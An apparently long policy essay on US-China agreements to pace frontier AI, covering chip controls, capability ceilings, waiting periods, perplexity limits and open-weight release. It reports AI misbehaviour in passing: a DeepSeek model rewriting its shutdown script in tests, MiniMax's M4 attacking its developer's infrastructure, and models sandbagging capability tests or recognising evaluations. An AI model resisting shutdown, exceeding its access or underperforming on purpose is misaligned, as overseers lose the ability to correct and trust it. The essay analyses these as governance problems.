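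Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be about 77,000 chips, or 4 percent of China's compute, at about $31,000 a chip, the 2025 price of an H100 implied by the MIRI draft. On 17 November, the day after Washington tightened its rules, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She didn't say why, or whether shipments would resume. The halt raised doubts about the whole arrangement for licensing chip sales to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

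Americans who favour the controls argue that they protect the US lead and give Washington leverage, since China has more reason to sign a pledge if it expects to lose a race. On this view, a country should give up its advantages only as part of a treaty. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued instead that abandoning the Chinese market would harm the United States.

A Chinese negotiator could answer that the controls give Washington leverage only if China can get them eased by making concessions. Amodei's plan would keep the controls even after China began to cooperate, so China would accept a second limit and remain under the first. This is a strong objection to a freeze, but Beijing has weakened it by restricting H200 imports itself to help Chinese manufacturers. China therefore can't blame its whole shortage on Washington. It can fairly complain only about the chips it wanted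 and couldn't buy, which are mostly better than the H200.

The two sides could use the export controls to enforce the pledge, rather than as an additional restriction. For example, they could set China's ceiling at 4 million H100-equivalents, twice its present compute, and the United States could license the difference in four lots of 500,000, one after each six months without a serious breach. China could then reach its ceiling. If the pledge failed after a year, the United States would have sold half the chips and could withhold the rest.

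Keeping some of the chips in third countries would reduce the American risk further, because Washington could press the host country to cut off access. But it would also make China's compute depend on American goodwill, so Beijing would probably insist on keeping a large share of the chips in China. Even if a pledge left present controls in place, the United States would need to promise not to tighten them while the pledge lasted, since Washington loosened its rules in January and tightened them again in November.

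## Setting limits on capability and waiting periods

Under a fixed limit on compute, models keep improving as developers find better methods. A *capability ceiling* instead bars developers in both countries from building a model above a stated level of measured ability, however little compute it takes. But the leading country would reach the ceiling long before the other.

### Fixed and rising ceilings

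If the agreement sets the ceiling at the level of the illustrative leader's best model on the day of signing, the leader has to stop at once, but its 6-month lead means the follower can carry on for 6 months before the ceiling affects it. An American senator could call the Chinese promise empty, because China would have agreed only not to build models it couldn't build yet.

Beijing could answer that its promise applies when it is needed. If the United States stopped alone, China could catch up in month 6 and pull ahead in month 7. A Chinese promise to stop at the same level answers Bessent's objection to pausing, so it has some value even though it takes effect only when China could overtake.

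The pledge has value, but Washington would have to trust it for six months while giving up its lead, and by then China would have less to lose by breaking it. The software overhang would give American developers some protection, because if China broke the pledge in month 7, they could put six months of stored improvements into their next model. A Chinese negotiator would worry about those improvements, because they would also let the United States gain more by breaking the pledge itself.

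The ceiling can also rise on a schedule, as in Plan A. Suppose it rises each month by half the progress the leader used to make in a month, while the follower keeps its old speed. The table shows the lead in months of progress at that speed.

| Month | Lead under a fixed ceiling | Whom it binds | Lead under a rising ceiling | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Leader | 6 | Leader |
| 3 | 3 | Leader | 4.5 | Leader |
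| 6 | 0 | Both | 3 | Leader |
| 9 | 0 | Both | 1.5 | Leader |
| 12 | 0 | Both | 0 | Both |

The rising ceiling costs the leader less each month, but it leaves the follower unbound for twice as long. In general,

months until the follower reaches the ceiling = 6 / (*f* − *r*)

where *f* is the follower's speed and *r* is the speed at which the ceiling rises, both as fractions of the old speed. With *f* at 1 and *r* at 0.5, the answer is 12. If the follower slowed to 60 percent because it had fewer new American advances to copy, the answer would be 60 months. At 50 percent or less, it would never arrive. (The earlier estimate of 60 percent assumed that the United States had stopped completely, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.)

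A drafter should therefore pay more attention to how fast the ceiling rises than to where it starts. Both delegations could accept a ceiling that rises 50 percent annually after signing and still have very different expectations about whether China would ever catch up.

### Duties that begin at a threshold

A *conditional duty* takes effect only when a model crosses an agreed threshold. Suppose that crossing it triggers a 4-month pause, and that without a pause the leader would cross in month 3 and the follower in month 9. The result depends on who has to pause.

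| Who pauses | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, as soon as either crosses | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Each country, when its own model crosses | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months, after narrowing to 2 |
| Only a country whose model sets a new world record | 4 months | None | 2 months |

If both countries must pause when either one crosses a capability threshold, the leader can choose when the follower has to stop. An American company could cross the threshold just as a Chinese rival was about to start a large training run. Pausing each country only when it crosses the threshold itself avoids this problem and probably sounds fairest, but it again delays both countries equally. China would narrow the gap for a few months, then lose that gain when it reached the threshold and had to pause.

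The defensive catch-up period from the China Books Review essay works like the last row, the only one of the three that permanently shortens the lead. If the pause were longer than the lead, the rule would correct itself, because a follower that passed the leader would set the new record and have to wait in turn.

The essay also suggests that, in exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could offer selected Chinese firms of systemic importance controlled access to Mythos, which they could use right away to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would conduct the tests, and a cap would limit the firms' use of the model. This would make the catch-up period useful to defenders in both countries, but a Chinese bank would have to show American engineers where its systems were weakest. Beijing would be much more likely to accept if Chinese staff could run the tests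 themselves, though Washington would then have less control over what else they did with the model.

### Waiting periods

In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei applies the 60-to-90-day waiting period only to frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities". These models could not help improve later models until the period ended, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei is trying to distinguish the routine help that AI has given developers for years, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

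Anthropic's 14-day trial applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the shorter period to investor pressure, though Amodei said Anthropic might extend it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) was scathing. It supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

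In a pledge between countries, the definition of "frontier" may matter more than the length of the waiting period. If it means the best models in the world, a Chinese developer that stays four months behind never advances the frontier and never has to wait. If it means the developer's own best model, developers in both countries have to wait each time they improve on it. If the pledge doesn't specify which, the two governments could disagree about whether a Chinese developer has to wait the first time one finishes a new model.

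*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers the most careful design. A developer would file a model's *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact weights that changes if anyone alters them, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing during a waiting period, which would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. It could keep training the model during the wait, because blocking further training would tempt developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused research pile up.

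The proposal includes an emergency exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another that could counter it, the auditor can release the new model early, but only for that purpose. In a pledge between rivals, each government would want to know immediately when the other had used this exception, and probably why.

Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would let a developer avoid waiting by releasing a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before. annawang's rule compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new wait. It also sets a minimum level of capability below which no model has to wait. This spares harmless models, but it would also exempt the trailing country's models if the minimum lay between the two countries' best models.

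During a waiting period, developers also continue research with the previous model, which is usually almost as good. This is why Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a much smaller delay than the year or two that Amodei hopes pacing can provide. A longer wait would force developers to use weaker models. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier may do or assist with AI research.

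If only the United States observed that rule, American researchers would be using models from nine months ago, while Chinese laboratories could do research with their newest models, which on most tests match the American models of four to seven months ago. Chinese researchers would then have the better tools. A wait that binds only the leader should therefore be shorter than the capability gap. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is short enough, but anything much longer needs a real Chinese commitment.

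The rule should also cover outside use, because Anthropic's promise concerns its own research. If Anthropic sold a new model on the day it was finished, a Chinese laboratory with a customer account might use the model for AI research two weeks before Anthropic did. The simplest fix is to delay the release until the waiting period ends.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. That seems right for a short wait. But these other ways include tighter chip controls, and Beijing is unlikely to match a US precaution if Washington imposes new restrictions on China at the same time.

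### Requiring evidence before each step

The parties could also let each developer pass a threshold once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, takes this approach by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that such limits are needed to ensure that people remain in control of the future.

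*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Those gaps are reasonable in an opening proposal to other companies, but two governments would have to fill them before they could sign it.

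The same standard of evidence can delay the two countries by different amounts. If the leader needs 2 months to assemble a convincing safety case and the follower needs 5, the lead grows by 3 months. The lead could shrink instead if the follower's regulator were lenient and approved its models in a week. Sharing monitoring tools would help even out the time needed for safety cases, since neither side would have to wait for a method the other already had.

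The evidence may also be impossible to get. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that there is no known way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that one is unlikely soon. Without that evidence, the ceiling would stay in place indefinitely. The leader loses a month of lead for every month a fixed ceiling lasts, so Washington would be under more pressure than Beijing to decide that the evidence was good enough.

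### OpenAI's yardstick

All these designs need a measure of ability. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He argues that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data.

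A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually appeared probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, and developers call it *pretraining loss* when they measure it after pretraining.

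Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/64. The log-perplexity is ln 64 divided by 4, or 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that assigned every token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

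OpenAI published log-perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear once scores fell below 0.8. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act.

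A perplexity limit, unlike a compute cap, stays current when developers find ways to build the same model with fewer operations. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluator METR, speaking personally, who made this point but was not sure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around.

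### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's own pretraining loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, it does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and developers reward good results.

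Kaplan used OpenAI's models as examples. The capability scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and the losses from Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's internal capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

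A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic saw the same pattern in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit adopted just after GPT-4 might therefore not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the proposal is more relevant now than it would have been a year ago.

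Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly due to AI, as early as 2027. If so, developers held at a pretraining limit might find much better ways to use the time.

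In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capability progress a perplexity limit would miss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a line predicting each model's score on Epoch's public capability index from its release date and its perplexity before reinforcement learning. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (range 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3-point annual rise for the open-weight frontier as a whole.

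If this also holds for closed models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would work much like the rising ceiling in the first table. The leader would continue at about half speed, while the follower would keep its full speed until it reached the limit. A 6-month lead would disappear in about 12 or 13 months, or 9 to 24 across Ivanov's range. American negotiators might prefer that to a fixed ceiling on ability, but people who want to prevent dangerous models from appearing would find it much too weak.

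Kaplan's alternative is to track loss alongside a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Waiting periods could be combined with these measures. The speedup in AI research is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, and evaluators can measure it to some extent. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that finding required embedded evaluators, and no Chinese company has given an American evaluator such access.

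Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A ceiling on training runs at that level would not have restricted them.

### Comparing Chinese and American scores

Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity even when the prediction is equally good. In the example above, the first model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. Suppose another developer's model gives the text the same probability but splits it into six tokens instead of four. Its log-perplexity is ln 64 divided by 6, or 0.69, compared with 1.04 for the first model. A limit at 0.8 would stop the second model and permit the first, although both predict the text equally well.

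This already affects the American companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees answered that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan likewise warns against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves, rather than just their shapes, because each company uses its own data and units.

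The adjustment is easy if everyone tests on the same documents. Evaluators can add up the bits each model needs to encode the whole document, and this total doesn't depend on how the model splits the text. The first two models in the example both need 6 bits.

Choosing the documents would be harder. Scores per character can't be compared across languages, because a Chinese character carries much more information than an English letter. A model trained mainly on Chinese would also probably predict English less well than its general ability would suggest. An English test would therefore understate its ability and give its developer more room under the limit, and a Chinese test would do the same for an American model. The parties could use equal amounts of both languages and judge each model by its better result. They should write or collect the documents after training ends, so that no model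 has already seen them.

The type of text seems to matter less. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, computer code and miscellaneous material, and got much the same result with each. But those were all open-weight models whose developers had also published the versions from before reinforcement learning, which made the measurements possible. Outsiders can therefore check many Chinese scores themselves, but they have to take OpenAI's and Anthropic's on trust. Beijing could reasonably refuse any limit based on American companies' figures until those companies let an agreed evaluator test their models.

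A general capability index doesn't miss the effects of reinforcement learning, but it has its own problems. Epoch AI's index adjusts statistically for the difficulty of each benchmark, according to *Epoch AI*, a profile of the institute. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and overlaps so little with the public data that the two sets of scores aren't comparable. A Chinese company's internal index would have the same problem. Models from both countries would have to be tested on many of the same benchmarks to be placed on one scale.

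Even with a shared index, the two countries could dispute the results. Frontier models improve by 16.6 points a year by Epoch's method, so a 6-month lead is about 8 points. A measurement error of 3 points would equal roughly two months of progress, or a third of that lead. A sensible ceiling would include a margin for error and a rule for retesting models that fall within it.

### Hidden ability

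A capability ceiling would give developers, who normally want their models to look capable, a reason to make models near the limit look weak. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how they could do this if capability were measured by perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agrees that developers could easily sabotage a model's performance on a known set of documents.

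A developer could also cheat on capability tests by training a model to fail questions that look like a test or by submitting a weaker version. An evaluator can make the first method harder by briefly training the submitted model on the test tasks. If its score then rises far more than such training would normally explain, the original score probably understated its ability. Selling a model also makes cheating harder, since a company can't easily advertise abilities that its certified test results say the model lacks. That protection doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, which are the ones that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

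Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained, and expects the main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. A model could then do worse on the official test than in ordinary use without anyone at the developer intending it or even knowing. The pledge should therefore require developers to report later evidence of greater ability, and should treat those that report promptly much more leniently than those that conceal it.

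Hashes would let inspectors detect substituted models. Each government could give the other the hash of every model it tested, without revealing the weights, and an inspector could later confirm that the model in use was the one that passed. But hashes can't rule out a stronger model that was never submitted. To find one, inspectors would need to know what the country's chips had been used for.

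## Matching limits on open-weight release and distillation

A limit on releasing weights is much easier to check than a capability ceiling, because a developer can hide a model on its own servers but can't publish one in secret. It is also harder to make fair. If both countries promised not to publish the weights of their best models, OpenAI and Anthropic could continue as before, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have to change how they do business.

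### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The release of Kimi K3 gives an idea of what that promise would require giving up. Moonshot AI unveiled the model on 16 July 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that it beat every rival on a front-end coding leaderboard in blind tests by developers. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 27 July the company put all 2.8 trillion parameters online, a record by Moonshot's account, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

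A company that is short of chips has a good reason to publish its model's weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Moonshot could still earn money from those companies. According to Willison (2026), its licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to make a separate agreement with it.

Trust is another reason. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (paid access to a model on the developer's servers). A customer who downloads the weights doesn't have to send data to China.

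The Chinese government benefits too. Domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to a published model, and banks, ministries and the armed forces can run it offline. Foreign developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt such models to "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, an American congressional commission, raises the same concern.

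There are exceptions on both sides. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing its weights. Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December by Sebastian Raschka's calculation. A ban on open-weight release would therefore restrict Amazon but not ByteDance, though it would still mainly affect Chinese developers.

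Limiting open-weight release may also become a smaller sacrifice for China. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that as models become more expensive to train, Chinese companies will be more tempted to keep them closed and charge for them. If they were going to do that anyway, a promise not to publish the weights would not constrain them, and Beijing would be seeking unearned credit for it.

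### A permanent breach that everyone can see

Inspectors can stop an illegal training run if they discover it, but nobody can take back published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies stayed in circulation.

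Users can easily remove the safeguards trained into an open model, and the download doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with filters and 40 percent without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Publishing weights also weakens the other limits in a pledge, because a secret project in any country could start from those weights and skip the most expensive part of the work.

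The size of the best models gives some protection. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. That is just above the 16-chip threshold for registering a cluster under the MIRI draft. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to use such models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has the compute, already has better models. Size is a much weaker barrier to a criminal group that can rent 18 chips than to a lone hacker.

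Each country can test a model the other has released without anyone's permission. The American and British institutes published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before the weights appeared, and didn't need to enter a Chinese data centre to do it. Beijing has no comparable way to check an American promise about how a company uses an unreleased model.

Testing a model after its weights are published can show that the release broke a pledge, but it can't reverse the release. A pledge should therefore require a delay between the first hosted version of a model and the release of its weights. K3's delay was 11 days, which was enough for a preliminary assessment but probably not for a thorough one. The pledge would also have to cover leaks, because otherwise a government could tolerate an anonymous upload and blame it on thieves.

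### What Beijing has said about dangerous open models

President Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot unveiled K3. The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body with 29 founding members, was launched at the same event. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must remain "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual complaint about American chip controls.

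*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the first remark was not a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. Many listeners thought it was, but Webster makes the better case. The phrase about open source goes back to a Chinese plan of 2017, before modern language models existed, and Beijing habitually pairs development with security without saying which comes first. Since the government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, Webster infers that officials considered the risk acceptable. They might judge a later model differently, particularly if it threatened Chinese computer systems.

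Chinese scholars have already proposed limits. At a roundtable convened by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open models, submit frontier ones to security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish those that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The vulnerability criterion is very broad, because almost any model that is good at programming can find some.

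The government has considered limits too, though not necessarily for safety. In the summer the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. One option was to stop foreigners from downloading the weights while still letting them use the models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to control releases in the way Washington had become able to with models like Mythos. After a formal proposal for export controls in October, the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models but was not doing so.

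The most detailed rules come from a company, DeepSeek, which published a policy on 3 December that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. The policy also calls for comparing each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

- **L1:** weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it under standard procedures.
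- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model is to its red lines, apply safeguards, test it without filters and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** as strong as the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a safety margin below the red lines.

According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek can hold up a model's release based on its highest risk in any one area, so a mediocre model that is excellent at hacking could still be delayed. But DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The committee members come from the company's own teams, though it can invite outside experts.

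Because the tiers are relative, other companies' releases move them. If Moonshot publishes a very strong model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one under the L1 procedures, so the least careful developer loosens the rule for everyone else. The L3 threshold depends mostly on what American companies sell. If they stopped releasing better models, a Chinese developer four months behind would, at its old speed, catch up in about four months and then face the strictest review. DeepSeek has adopted something close to a reciprocal rule without any agreement, but an American government couldn't rely on it because the company can rewrite it.

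MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has gone beyond a policy by withholding some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and offering them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). In testing, M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. American negotiators could cite this as evidence that limits on release are compatible with an open-weight business, though they might be unhappy that the full version went only to Chinese institutions.

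### Four possible matches

The first two options below apply one rule to both countries. In the other two, China limits open release and the United States accepts a different duty in return.

| Match | What the United States loses | What China loses |
|---|---|---|
| Common capability threshold for publishing weights | Cheap Chinese models for its businesses, and some open models of its own | Open release of its best models |
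| Delay before release | Early sales, if the rule covers closed models | Users and outside hosting during the delay |
| American limit on internal use of unreleased models | Research speed | Open release of models above the threshold |
| American limit on closed deployment | Revenue and foreign customers | Open release above the threshold, and some access to American models |

*A common threshold.* Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes a post by the Chinese state broadcaster that set two conditions for talks. The parties should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and American rules must bind American companies equally. A threshold based on a model's hacking or weapons ability would fit the first condition better than one based on general intelligence. It would formally meet the second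 but restrict few American companies in practice, since few publish the weights of models near the frontier.

A fixed threshold would cover more models each year until it covered every Chinese flagship. A drafter could let the threshold rise by allowing a model's weights to be published once an equally capable closed model has been on sale for, say, six months. A Chinese model four months behind would wait two months, and one seven months behind wouldn't wait at all. But American companies would then decide when the six months began. If they kept their best models off the market, a Chinese developer that caught up could wait indefinitely, so Beijing would need a maximum waiting time.

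Chinese developers already accept short delays before releasing weights, such as the 11 days for K3. With a 90-day delay, a model that was four months behind at launch would be about seven months behind when its weights appeared. The developer would lose customers, particularly if it had too few chips to serve them itself. The delay would hardly slow Chinese research, because the developer could use the model in the meantime. A limit on open release mainly reduces China's revenue and influence, so negotiators can't simply enter it in the delay formula and trade it for months of American lead.

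An equal limit on American companies would keep their new closed models off the market for the same 90 days. Both sides would lose sales. But American companies could still use their new models internally, while Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so Beijing would probably prefer no delay.

One possible exchange would trade limits on open release for limits on internal use. China would not publish the weights of models above the threshold, and American companies would observe a waiting period before using their own models above it for research. This addresses what each side most fears. Washington worries about dangerous weights that anyone can download, and Beijing worries about American models that improve their successors in private.

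Anyone could check whether China was keeping its promise, but only people inside American companies could check the American one, so China would need reports from embedded evaluators it had reason to trust. China could also enforce the agreement in an unusual way, by publishing the withheld weights if the United States cheated. That threat would be credible for a model whose release was withheld mainly at a commercial loss. It would be much less credible for a model that could damage Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, and the pledge is meant to cover models of this kind. I expect short terms, perhaps three months, would work better than threats, because China could decide about each new model after seeing the latest evidence.

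*Open release for closed deployment.* An American negotiator can argue that the United States has already done its part by restricting closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing its frontier models to anyone outside the country, and Fable and Mythos were off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The unpublished "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which followed a 2 June executive order, exempts open-weight models. The Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do.

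A Chinese negotiator would answer that the June order was denial more than restraint, because it kept American technology from foreigners. The exemption also followed pressure from American technology companies. But the order did put the United States at some disadvantage. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China", since foreign customers who lost access to Claude had a reason to try Chinese open models. If China limited open release at the same time, those customers would have no alternative, and the American loss would be smaller.

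A fairer version would restrict deployment according to a model's danger, whichever country it came from. Companies in both countries would offer models above the threshold only as hosted services, to customers whose identity they had checked. American companies would find this easy because they already work that way. Chinese companies would need enough chips to serve customers that other companies now serve, and some assurance that Washington wouldn't block their services. Without these, customers in much of the world could get models this dangerous only from American services.

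Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The United States would then compete with China for users, but a common limit on open-weight release would also be more equal, because American developers would have more to lose from it.

### The distillation dispute

On 22 July, after Moonshot launched K3 but before it released the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused the company of developing the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. "We have information," he wrote in a post quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He also wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent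 threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

China's Commerce Ministry replied five days later, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The timing argument is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can distil late in training, after the long pretraining stage.

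The public evidence supports the claim that some distillation took place, but doesn't show how much it contributed to K3. *America First* states with certainty that K3 borrowed something from American models, yet describes its evidence as "a few interesting tweets". Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that in October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning through large volumes of requests, and added new defences. By then, the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation.

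A pledge would have to define what it bans. Kratsios called "legitimate" distillation vital to open innovation and objected to the large-scale, covert kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) distinguishes the two by scale and authorisation, and treats using fake accounts and breaking terms of service as illegitimate. This distinction is workable, but the American companies hold the records of who asked their models what, so Beijing would want a neutral evaluator to examine those records before it punished a Chinese company.

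### Why a distillation ban counts as restraint

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, so a ban worded identically for both countries mainly slows the follower. Suppose, for illustration, that China would advance at 80 percent of its former speed without distillation. Nobody has measured the real figure. Over a year, China would make 9.6 months' worth of progress while the United States made 12, and a 6-month lead would grow to 8.4. To keep the lead at 6 months, the United States would also have to give up 2.4 months' worth of progress.

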